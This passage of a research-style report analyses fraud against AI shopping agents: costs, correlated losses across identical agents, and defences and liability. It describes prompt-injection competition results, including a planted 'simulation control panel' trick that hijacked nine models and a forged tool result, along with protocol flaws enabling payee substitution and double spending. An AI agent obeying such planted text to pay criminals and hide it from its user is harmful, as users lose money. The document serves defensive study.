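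Satyam and colleagues also model a way to make cash-out harder. In their model, AI agents pose as victims until a scammer reveals the receiving account, which a bank can then close. Scamming becomes unprofitable once enough of the apparent victims are fake. Scammers defend themselves by looking for signs that they are talking to a machine. Defenders also benefit from agents being identical copies, because a fake shop that targets agents would find it harder to spot a bank's test agent when it can run the same model as a customer's agent and try to buy the same drill.

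### Cheating people instead

Criminals have reason to switch to attacking agents only if it earns more than cheating people would with the same time, money and receiving accounts. People have more to lose. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by Satyam and colleagues. That is at least nine times what Muse's first users were spending per year, even by the higher of the rough estimates based on its launch. An attacker would have to take $40 from each of about 500 agents to match the average British investment scam.

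AI is also making it cheaper to cheat people. In the marketplace experiment in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the AI sellers asked for a $70 delivery fee, or $35 in advance if the buyer hesitated. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in payment. Running them all, including the buyers' side, cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation and about 2.5 cents per payment.

Three of the four kinds of simulated buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller played along. The fourth, who wanted proof that the seller was a real and findable person, paid in 21%. But in the 16 of these conversations where the model Kimi invented a phone number, that buyer paid every time.

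Suppose real people are far warier and only 5% of them pay $35. To fill seven receiving accounts with a total of $70,000, a criminal would need 2,000 victims, which would take 40,000 conversations and cost $600. The attack on agents, at 8% compliance and $40 each, would have to reach about 21,900 agents and would cost $5,440. On these assumptions, cheating people is cheaper as long as attracting each person to the conversation costs less than about 12 cents. That cost could well be higher, because marketplaces close suspicious accounts and criminals have to replace them. Attacking agents becomes cheaper if a criminal can buy a ready-made attack for $100, which would reduce the total cost to about $540.

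Longer scams may also become cheaper. The consultancy BCG estimates that the cost of scams could fall by 90% or more once AI can run them from start to finish, and that the number of successful scams could at least double. BCG says models can't quite do this yet but may be able to run scams lasting days or weeks within one or two years. It gives no detailed calculation, and it is advising banks to spend money on defences. Cheaper conversations would not increase the supply of receiving accounts, so if successful scams doubled, criminals would compete harder for those accounts and cash-out would become more expensive, including for those who attack agents.

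Personalised phishing shows that a lower cost doesn't always make a method attractive. AI has made it cheap compared with human labour, but it still costs far more than spam. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) had AI look up about 7,700 people online and write an email to each. The emails cost about $0.03 each and almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing, although BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, puts the increase at a factor of 2.4. A million such emails would cost $30,000, whereas spammers charged $80 to send a million emails in 2008. Tripling the clicks does not justify paying 375 times as much, unless filters stop most of the generic emails or each click is worth a lot.

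When criminals choose between targeting people and agents, the price of a working attack may matter as much as how easily agents can be fooled. As long as each new attack costs thousands of dollars to find, many criminals will make more money by continuing to cheat people. If someone sells working attacks for a hundred dollars, agents become a competitive target even if they comply only a modest share of the time.

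A criminal who already runs a fake shop can target both people and agents. They have already paid for the site and the receiving account and worked to attract visitors, so they need to count only the extra cost of fooling agents. If adding text aimed at agents costs $50 and 500 agents visit the shop anyway, the addition pays for itself when 0.83% of them, or about four, comply.

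## Estimating how many agents one attack can reach

A criminal can practise an attack on their own copy of a shopping agent, but the attack will only work on other people's copies if they behave the same way. If they do, one good attack could cheat hundreds of thousands of agents instead of a few hundred. Computer security experts argued about a similar danger twenty years ago, when almost every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows.

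### The danger of identical software

A monoculture is a population so alike that one weakness exposes most of its members at once. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every plant is the same variety. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Windows, which then had a market share of over 90%. Malicious programs such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same flaws. A spare computer helps when a machine breaks down by chance, but an attack that works on the first machine will also work on an identical spare, so limiting the damage requires a different kind of computer.

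One of the report's authors later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier describes three flaws in the argument:

- Computers with the same software still differ in their settings, networks and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%.
- Diversity costs money and expertise. Experts who lock down one system may protect it better than less skilled staff can protect two.
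- A few suppliers provide little diversity. Potatoes in South America come in hundreds of varieties, but a company can choose between only two or three kinds of software.

The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Bruce Schneier) defended monocultures more strongly. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they argue that running the same software everywhere is a sensible defence if each copy also varies automatically in ways that frustrate attackers. Schneider (2008) gives the reasoning in more detail in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a workshop report for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. He divides attacks into three kinds, and the table adds an equivalent of each for shopping agents.

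| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Shopping agent equivalent | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Poor settings | A spending limit that the agent can raise by itself | Safer, because experts can choose good settings once for everyone |
| Technology | Flaws in the program | Hidden text that hijacks the model | More dangerous, because every copy has the flaw |
| Trust | Misplaced trust in another party | A fake shop that looks honest | Needs a separate defence either way |

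The workshop's experts favoured a monoculture because they thought poor settings were probably the most common weakness. Against technology attacks, they recommended software that randomly rearranges its layout in memory, so that an attack written for one copy usually crashes another instead of taking it over. A crash does little harm if a shopping agent merely abandons a purchase, though it can be disastrous for an air force.

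A provider could imitate this by giving users' agents slightly different instructions or models, so that a criminal's own copy would be a worse guide to how the others behave. Such variation would probably help less than it does with ordinary software, because planted text is written in plain language and can survive small changes that would break an attack on a computer's memory.

### Shared decisions without an attacker

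Researchers also use the word monoculture for a problem that involves no crime. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet they end up with worse employees on average than if both had ranked the candidates themselves. This can happen because the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. A separate ranking would have given an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

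Shopping agents could cause a similar loss if they all preferred the same mediocre shop. But that would lower the average quality of purchases in normal times, whereas attacks on a monoculture cause rare, large losses.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, now consider shared algorithms less of a problem than critics had supposed. They argue that because the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left without one but not how many people are. This doesn't apply to fraud, because the number of victims isn't fixed. They also argue that a fault may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces all the results than when many algorithms interact, and this does apply to fraud.

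### The same average with a much worse bad year

Suppose that a million agents each have a 1% chance of losing money to fraud in a given year. On average there will be 10,000 victims, whether or not the agents share their weaknesses. Sharing changes how much the number varies from year to year:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

N is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of a loss, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents. If the correlation is 0, an agent is equally likely to lose money whether or not another one does. If it is 1, they all lose money together or not at all. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical year is from the average.

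| Correlation | Average victims | Standard deviation | A pattern that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 | 9,800 to 10,200 victims in about 95% of years |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,500 | 109,000 victims in one year out of 11, and none in the rest |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 | A million victims in one year out of 100, and none in the rest |

With this many agents, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between losses makes the standard deviation more than 300 times what it would be if losses were independent.

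Adding more agents doesn't remove the risk either. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write the formula for the average of many agents' behaviour:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent. As the number of agents, N, grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same.

Correlated losses are a problem for insurers, who rely on large numbers of customers to make losses predictable. If each victim loses $200, the average loss is $2 million a year, or $2 per agent. If losses are independent, an insurer with $2.04 million can pay all claims in nearly every year. In the pattern for a correlation of 0.1, it needs almost $22 million for the bad year, and if all agents fail together it needs $200 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports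 that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of AI models, and considers correlated losses a serious risk for insurers.

Banks that refund victims face the same costs and must also process the claims. Ten thousand claims spread evenly over a year is fewer than 200 a week, but a successful attack on a popular agent could produce 109,000 claims within days.

Past losses can also be badly misleading. With a correlation of 0.1, there is a 62% chance of five years in a row without a victim, and a bank that based its reserves on those years would set aside nothing. A forecaster who gives only the most likely number of victims would likewise say zero, even though the average is 10,000. It is more useful to give the probabilities of more than, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 victims.

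The value of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has good data on the correlation between real agents' fraud losses. Tests usually measure how often one model fails, which helps estimate p but not ρ. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that testing agents in isolation can miss the risk that many similar agents will fail together. A better guide to ρ is whether an attack that works on one agent also works on others, which researchers call transfer.

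### A competition to hijack 13 models

The largest test of whether attacks transfer between models came from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000.

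Each scenario gave the model an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email for anything urgent. Participants wrote part of the material the model would read, like the text of a marketing email. In most scenarios, they had to make the model take a particular harmful action and leave it out of its final message to the user. Concealment matters for fraud because a theft the user doesn't notice can continue for longer.

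Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, trying each on every model that could process it.

Attacks that had beaten the strongest model transferred best. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on models that were easier to fool. A criminal who wants to reach most of the market therefore has a reason to practise on the hardest target. Judging by how often attacks succeeded against each model, it would take about 200 attempts to beat Claude Opus 4.5 once, compared with 12 for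 Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the successful attack would probably work on many rival agents too.

In an attack that worked especially widely, one participant planted text telling the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, so that it would treat the text as commands from the system. Sixty-three versions of this text, with only small differences, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

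Successful attacks did not always work again on the same model, but among the Claude and GPT models, at least half did. If success were only luck, about one in 200 successful attacks would have worked again on Claude Opus 4.5. Some wordings therefore work much more often than the low average success rate suggests, and a criminal could find them by testing attacks in advance.

The competition made hijacking easier than it usually is for a criminal. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers had asked companies to turn off any extra filters they normally used, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have made the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are. The range of 44% to 81% comes from only 44 attacks, which the researchers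 ran once each per model. Every copy of a model also received the same conversation, while real users ask their agents for different things.

The models are also no longer the newest. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated the attacks on a later Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks had been written for older models, so some of that improvement may disappear once people design attacks for the new one. The organisers planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, and a forecaster should replace these rates with those of the latest round. Whether attacks on the strongest models still transfer so well matters more than any single model's score.

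### Counting the attacks needed to break every model

A transfer rate describes one attack at a time, but a criminal can use several. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for this. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models:

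SAR = (1/M) × min { |V| : |∪ C(x)| / M ≥ 1 − δ }

M is the number of models, and V is a set of |V| attacks. C(x) is the set of models that attack x breaks, and ∪ combines these sets for all the attacks in V. δ is the share of models that may survive. For a group of eight models, SAR is 1/8 if one attack breaks them all and 1 if each model needs its own attack. A low SAR therefore indicates a monoculture, even if the models come from different companies.

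The researchers used the measure to study distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. They first tested groups of models from several developers. They then trained the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and later from a Claude Opus model, and repeated the test each time. The table multiplies SAR by the number of models to give the average number of attacks needed.

| Goal | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus |
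|---|---|---|---|
| Break all eight models in the large group | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Break half of the large group | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Break all six models in the medium group | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Distillation from shared teachers made the models easier to break as a group. But even before that extra training, about two attacks were enough to break half of the large group, so a criminal targeting only part of the market may not need distillation to make competing models more alike.

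Only part of the fall in the number of attacks comes from shared weaknesses. Extra training can also weaken each model individually, and a model that complied with the harmful request before any attack counted as already broken. In a separate test of ten small models, SAR fell by 15.0% while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%, which suggests that their weaknesses became more alike. A comparison with models trained on different teachers would be more convincing.

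The experiment also bears only indirectly on fraud. The researchers tried to make models answer harmful requests, not to steal from agents, and they could use the models' internal calculations to design attacks, which a criminal can't do with a commercial agent whose model is secret. The researchers' search may also have missed more efficient combinations of attacks, so the true numbers could be lower. The trend is more useful to a forecaster than the figure of 3.8, which is a poor guide to how many attacks it would take to reach every shopping agent.

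### How alike agents really are

Two copies of the same agent can react differently to the same fake shop for several reasons:

- **Tools and permissions.** An agent that can't pay, or has to ask its user first, may read the same planted text and lose nothing.
- **Memory.** If an agent remembers that its user always buys tools from one shop, it may never open the criminal's page.
- **Setting.** A model that resists planted text in a restricted coding environment may still follow it when it operates a computer screen.
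- **Random output.** Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can obey an instruction once and ignore it the next time.

These differences protect agents that companies build for themselves more than they protect consumers' agents. A consumer product gives millions of people the same tools and default settings, and most of them probably never change the defaults. Random variation in agents' output also provides little protection, because a wording that works half the time still works on half the agents that read it.

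Agents from rival companies are alike because their developers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods to make them follow instructions, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Ross and colleagues tested for this similarity by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that was a sensible response to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and found that the rest was correlated across models. Even with a very large number of models, the variance of their average could not fall below about half the variance of a single model.

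More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a modest developer effect, and similar trading habits don't prove that models fall for the same scams. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a rival developer's agent will have different weaknesses.

Agents can also fail together because they read the same false information. In another part of the experiment, Ross and colleagues filled simulated markets with copies of one model at a time and showed every copy the same commentary, which claimed that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than it was. All three models always traded in the right direction with ordinary commentary, but only 42% to 68% of the time with the false commentary. The false commentary also told the agents to use the lower value, so it worked partly as a planted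 instruction. Fake reviews could have a similar effect on shopping agents, because every agent that searches for a cordless drill may find the same invented praise for a shop, whichever company made the agent.

### Repairing every copy at once

The best reason to think that a monoculture of agents will be less dangerous than one of personal computers is that providers can fix agents centrally. In 2003, Microsoft could write a patch for Windows, but each computer's owner had to install it. The provider of a consumer agent runs it and can change every user's copy within hours. Because the copies are identical, one good report from a victim can also reveal a weakness in all of them.

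Finding an attack will probably take longer than blocking it. Suppose a fake listing reaches 1,000 agents a day, the first buyers complain after a week, and the provider takes another day to block it. By then the listing will have reached 8,000 agents. Blocking it in an hour instead of a day would spare fewer than 1,000 of them, whereas discovering it on the second day would spare most of the 8,000. Providers could find attacks sooner by sending their own test agents to unfamiliar shops, or by looking for unusual numbers of payments to a new seller.

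A provider's fix may also be too narrow. The 63 versions of the simulation trick suggest that a criminal may need to change very little to get past a block on one wording. Retraining the model to resist the trick in any wording should last longer, but it takes more time and could make the agent refuse legitimate pages. A fake shop with no planted text doesn't exploit this kind of flaw, so the provider can only block such shops one by one as it finds them.

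A repair by one provider doesn't protect its rivals' customers. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found that companies do not share the reports they receive by default, so someone who discovers an attack that works on several companies' models has to tell each of them. Gray Swan gave the AI companies in its competition only the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and gave the full collection only to the British and American institutes. There are good reasons not to circulate working attacks widely, but how long an attack that transfers between rivals stays useful depends on when the last of them learns about it.

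### Whether more suppliers would help

Having several suppliers limits the damage only to the extent that their weaknesses differ. The table shows the standard deviation of the number of victims when the same million agents are divided equally among different numbers of suppliers. Each agent still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the correlation between agents from the same supplier is still 0.1. The average is 10,000 victims in every case.

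| Suppliers | If rivals' weaknesses are unrelated | If agents from rival suppliers are half as correlated as agents from the same one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,500 | 31,500 |
| 2 | 22,200 | 27,200 |
| 4 | 15,700 | 24,900 |
| 10 | 9,950 | 23,300 |

If suppliers' weaknesses are unrelated, using four suppliers halves the standard deviation. If agents from rival suppliers are half as correlated as copies of the same agent, even ten suppliers reduce it by only about a quarter. The transfer results make the second case more plausible, at least for attacks that work on the strongest models.

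The table also assumes that all suppliers' models resist attacks equally well, which they do not. Moving users from the most resistant model to a weaker one to increase diversity would raise the average number of victims. Schneier describes a related risk in computer networks, where an attacker who breaks into the weakest machine can use it to reach the others. This is less of a concern for shoppers, since a stranger's hijacked agent usually has no access to theirs, than for a company whose purchasing agents share accounts.

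Having more suppliers would therefore shrink the worst events, but probably less than fast discovery and repair would. Both could improve together if rival providers told each other about attacks.

### From a shared weakness to a number of victims

An agent that shares a weakness is in danger only if it encounters the attack. Computer worms could search for new victims by themselves, but a fake shop reaches only the agents that visit it. A single shop is therefore unlikely to cheat most of the agents that would fall for it.

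Search poisoning gives a rough idea of how many agents might visit a criminal's pages. One large campaign in the early 2010s drew more than 81,000 visits, equal to about 0.8% of Muse's first 10 million users. If 81,000 agents opened the pages and half complied, there would be about 40,000 victims, or fewer if users had to approve each purchase. If each victim lost $200, the total would be about $8 million. The criminal would need 800 accounts to receive that money at $10,000 per account, so the difficulty of cashing out might stop the attack before the provider did.

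A forecaster could treat tens of thousands of victims as a plausible bad outcome for one attack spread through web pages. An attack on a million agents would probably need to appear somewhere most agents look, such as a very large marketplace or an add-on that many use, and the criminal would also need a way to collect the money. Such an attack is unlikely, but it is worth forecasting separately because it could cost more than many ordinary years of fraud combined.

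## Allowing for defences and for who bears the loss

Multiplying current test results by future spending would probably overestimate fraud, because banks, card networks and AI companies will respond to losses. It would also predict the wrong kinds of fraud, because every defence blocks some methods and leaves others open. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how criminals targeting cards, banks and search engines adapted in the past.

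| Defence | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Where crime would probably move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | Spending above the user's limits | Bad purchases within the limits | Many small overcharges |
| Limited payment token | Reuse of stolen card details | Payments that a deceived agent makes | Fake shops |
| Identity check on the agent | Programs that pose as a customer's agent | Genuine agents that deal with dishonest sellers | Fake shops and hijacked seller accounts |
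| Fixed rules outside the model | Payments to anyone not on a list | Agents that may pay anyone | Persuading users to loosen the rules |
| Refunds taken back from the seller | Keeping the money from a fake sale | Payments that nobody can reverse | Cryptocurrency and instant transfers |

In the British and American figures, at most about half of the losses that a defence prevented reappeared elsewhere, so only some of the fraud would go where the last column shows.

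### Mandates and payment tokens

A mandate is useful only if shops and banks can check it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) makes this possible with three digitally signed records, which cover the user's instructions, the chosen basket and the payment. Changing a record invalidates its signature, so a seller can't turn permission to spend $89 into a charge of $890.

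An agent can make a bad choice even when the signatures are valid. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, attacked AP2 with prompt injection, directly and through planted text, and found it vulnerable to both. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also lists coercion of the agent among the protocol's vulnerabilities. If planted text persuades an agent to buy the wrong thing within the user's limits, the records will show a valid purchase.

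Overcharging is the simplest way to profit within a mandate. If the user allows up to $150, a dishonest seller can charge $149 for a drill worth $89. In American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, an American Express executive gave "if the cost of this product is below $300, buy it" as an example of a future instruction. A seller who can guess such a limit has a reason to price just under it. The seller must still get the agent to pass over cheaper offers, but Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* mentions studies in which an item's position on the page, or claims written for language models, swayed agents' choices.

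Payment tokens protect the card instead of the purchase. The Paypers reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, includes work on tokens tied to a particular agent. A thief who copies such a token should not be able to use it through another program.

Limits are harder to enforce across several purchases. Suppose a user allows $200 a month and the agent spends $150 at each of two shops. Each purchase is within the limit, and the shops don't know about each other. EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has proposed a shared service where the parties to a payment could look up what the user has allowed, including a running budget. It published the draft on 1 September and took comments until the end of the month. The draft is a basis for possible standards and isn't binding yet.

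### Checking the agent but not the seller

Identity checks help a shop tell a customer's agent from a criminal's program. American Express offers developers tools that register and verify agents and compare the basket with what the user wanted. EMVCo may later add a standard way to identify agents and mark their payments.

Shops currently have little information to guide them. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. 27% were sure that AI agents had already bought from them, and another 31% suspected it. There is no standard way to recognise an agent, so even those who were sure could be wrong. The most common obstacle to preparing for agents, which 39% named, was not knowing which technical standard to adopt.

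The Green Sheet argues that the payments industry has put far more effort into verifying agents than verifying sellers. PayPal, for example, automatically enrolled millions of its merchants to sell through AI services, and treated their membership as a sign that they were legitimate. A criminal can register a company, open a merchant account and obtain a valid security certificate before taking a single order. The agent, the mandate and the token would then all be genuine, but the buyer would still not receive the goods.

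Checking how long a seller has been trading and its refund record would make this harder, but would also keep out some honest new shops. Criminals would probably respond by buying or hijacking established seller accounts, much as search poisoners broke into websites that already ranked well.

### Fixed rules between the model and the money

A developer can also place an ordinary program between the model and the payment. The program checks each payment against written rules and blocks any payment that breaks them, even if a fraudster has misled the model.

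*APort Vault* is the largest test of this defence. Between March and August 2026, APort, a company that makes such a program, invited the public to trick an AI agent in a simulated bank, with $6,500 in prizes. The participants made 4,371 usable attempts in 1,128 sessions. APort's founder then replayed the attempts on 14 models from eight developers, with and without the check. Each attempt took place in one of five settings with different rules. In three settings, the agent could pay only one to three named recipients, and in another it could pay nobody.

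| Whom the agent could pay | Forbidden payments, model alone | Forbidden payments, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| One to three named recipients | 140 of 76,842 replays (0.18%) | 0 of 69,297 |
| Nobody | 5,362 of 22,320 replays (24.0%) | 0 of 20,109 |

The instructions in the setting that produced the 24% told the model to attempt a payment and said that a guard would intercept it, so that figure doesn't measure how easily people deceived the models. The first row is more informative, because the program had no failures there while still permitting a payment in 25,370 replays. It blocked 187 of the 25,640 transfers the models requested, 148 of them because of the recipient. The replays came from only 790 sessions, so the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.38% of sessions.

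One trick caused 112 of the 140 losses. The attacker's message contained a forged result from the bank's verification tool, which made it look as though the agent had already checked the recipient. This worked on seven of the 14 models but not on the program, which compares the actual recipient with the list and doesn't read the conversation.

No attack on these three settings made more than five models send a forbidden payment, so attacks transferred less easily between models than in Gray Swan's competition. The two results are hard to compare, because APort's participants spoke to the agent directly and only a payment to a forbidden recipient counted as a success.

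APort sells the check that its founder tested, but it published nearly all the data, so others can recompute the loss rates. A bigger problem for forecasters is that the zero loss rate depends on a list of approved recipients. In the setting without a list, the agent could pay anyone up to $50,000, and about 11% of replays produced a payment request with or without the check. The check allowed nearly all of those payments because they broke no rule. A shopping agent is closer to this setting, since a user who wants the cheapest drill can't name the seller in advance. Lists work better for regular bills and favourite shops.

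APort's test also included no ordinary customers, so it doesn't show how many honest payments strict rules would block. *Proof-Gated Signing*, the small study of agents with cryptocurrency wallets, does offer some evidence. It ran 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios stopped (of 140) | Harmless scenarios allowed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved recipients and services | 100 | 100 |
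| Trial run of the payment before signing | 81 | 117 |
| Trial run plus conditions enforced at payment | 131 | 117 |

The trial run failed whenever an attacker changed something between the check and the payment, for example by raising a fee. The full system also makes the wallet cancel the payment if the outcome is worse than the limits set at the check. A similar rule for card payments would reject any charge that didn't match the basket the user approved.

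All nine attacks that beat the full system stayed within its rules. Each consisted of 20 to 30 trades that lost about 1.8% each, little enough to pass as an ordinary trading cost. A total budget of $5,000 kept the losses between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with as much as $10,800 without it. But the budget also blocked nine of 200 harmless transactions in a separate test. The researcher designed both the attacks and the defence, so these rates don't predict results against real criminals. But they suggest that small overcharges will get past better checks, and that a cap on total spending will limit the losses more than a cap on each purchase.

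The user can still change the rules. A caller who claims to work for the agent's provider could ask a customer to raise a limit, or to add a "verification account" to the approved recipients. Criminals already know how to run this scam, because it is close to the one in which they pose as a bank and recommend a safe account. Some users grant too much access without any persuasion. Banks have detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts, and experts warn about sharing too much with these agents, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. An agent with the customer's full login may face no limits except the bank's own.

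### Payment systems that don't check the payee

Even a model that makes no mistakes can send money to a criminal if the software around it accepts a false payee. Louck, a researcher at Ariel University in Israel, found 33 vulnerabilities in three systems that let agents trade: CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents and Google's AP2. Most of them can be exploited whichever model the agent uses, because they are flaws in the payment software rather than in the model's judgement.

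Louck combined three of the flaws in CoralOS into one attack:

1. A criminal lists a service in the system's marketplace. CoralOS accepts the description without verifying who wrote it, so it can contain instructions for agents.
2. CoralOS puts each agent's secret key into the web addresses it uses, and its logs record them. Anyone who can read the logs can act as that agent.
3. A remote server supplies the address of the wallet to pay. CoralOS trusts it, and the payment goes to the criminal.

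According to Antipov's *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (2026), Fetch.ai's system similarly didn't verify that an agent's listed address belonged to that agent. Antipov also says that AP2 had weak checks on the payee, and that 11 of its 14 flaws also affected other versions of the software or followed from the protocol itself.

Another group of flaws lets someone use one permission twice, so a mandate to buy one drill could pay for two. Two parts of the system check the permission at the same moment, and both accept it before either marks it as used. In Louck's experiment, this happened in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and marking was a tenth of a millisecond, and in 57% when it was two milliseconds. An attacker who timed both requests exactly succeeded every time.

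These attacks may not work on every shopping agent. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on running systems, but established nearly all the AP2 flaws by analysing Google's example software, which a company might change before using it. None of the systems came with a list of approved payment destinations, which could have blocked some of the attacks. Louck's defence, a program placed between agents and sellers, stopped four of the five groups of model-independent attacks that it could inspect.

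Louck told the three developers about the flaws on 6 July 2026 and planned to publish working attacks on 4 October. Publication gives developers a deadline, but if they miss it, anyone can find a working attack with almost no effort.

Criminals pushed off the card networks may look for systems like these. Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that current versions of x402, a protocol for cryptocurrency payments between machines, don't reliably tie a payment to what it is meant to buy. Criminals may also need little effort to draw agents there. A fake shop could offer 5% off for paying in cryptocurrency, and an agent that looks for the lowest price might accept and give up its user's right to a refund.

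### Who pays now

American law limits what customers lose to unauthorised payments. For transfers from a bank account, including debit card payments, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the problem within two days of discovering it and $500 if they report it within 60 days. After that there is no limit, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). The limit for credit cards is $50. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and the card networks voluntarily waive the $50.

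It is unclear how these rules apply to agents. If a customer lends a debit card to a friend who spends too much, the bank may owe nothing for what the friend spends before the customer tells the bank to stop allowing it. The limit on credit card liability doesn't protect a customer from somebody who had authority to use the card. Giving card details to an AI agent might count as the same kind of permission. But the debit card exception doesn't apply to a person who obtained the card through fraud, and a customer could argue that a criminal who hijacks an agent has obtained the card that way. In January 2026 the association considered the question open but didn't call for immediate new regulation. Federal regulators had issued no specific guidance by then.

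A purchase from a fake shop is usually authorised, so these limits don't help. The customer has to ask for a chargeback because the goods never arrived.

Britain had no binding framework for payments by agents in mid-2026, according to The Payments Association. The competition regulator had said in March that existing consumer law applies to them. The Financial Conduct Authority's review of AI in retail finance, the Mills Review, came out in July, KPMG notes, but The Payments Association expected any policy statements only in 2027 or 2028. The British rule on refunds for scam transfers doesn't cover cards, and it is unsettled whether the rule protects a customer whose agent was tricked.

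European Union law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, though in most cases the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss. In November 2025 negotiators agreed to extend refunds to customers deceived by criminals who pose as their bank, but that change doesn't yet apply and wouldn't cover a payment to a fake shop chosen by an agent.

American Express has gone further than the law requires. In April 2026 it introduced the first protection from a card network for purchases made by agents, and an executive told American Banker that the company would cover errors involving the AI agent. How much fraud this covers depends on what counts as an error. An agent that buys a drill at a good price from a convincing fake shop has arguably followed its instructions, so the loss might not qualify.

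### Who should pay

The case for making users bear the loss is that they choose the agent, set its limits and benefit from the time it saves. A bank sees only a valid payment and can't tell whether the agent misunderstood its user or the user regrets the purchase. If refunds were automatic, some customers would blame their agent for purchases they had wanted. Some participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's discussions also thought banks shouldn't be liable when they didn't know another company was using an agent.

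The argument against making users bear the loss is that they can do very little to prevent the fraud. They can't inspect the model or see the pages it acted on. The provider can fix every copy of the model at once, and the seller's bank can close a fake shop's account. Suing the provider is rarely practical for a $200 loss. Hua and colleagues note that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

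The banks have an interest in the outcome too. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) names the six behind September's warning as NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They said customers don't know whether anyone will protect them or whom to contact when something goes wrong. Their proposals include disclosing when an agent takes part in a transaction and making agents' decisions more transparent. They also warned that agents may steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection; those methods may be worse for customers, but they also compete with the banks' cards.

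Fraud would probably take a larger share of spending if users bore the losses. Each user would lose too little to make investigating worthwhile, and the companies that could stop the fraud would save nothing by doing so. British scam losses fell relative to payments after banks were required to refund victims, and the banks with the most to lose improved most. A rule that left liability unclear would have much the same effect as making users pay, because few people would dispute a small purchase, such as a drill, with both a bank and an AI company.

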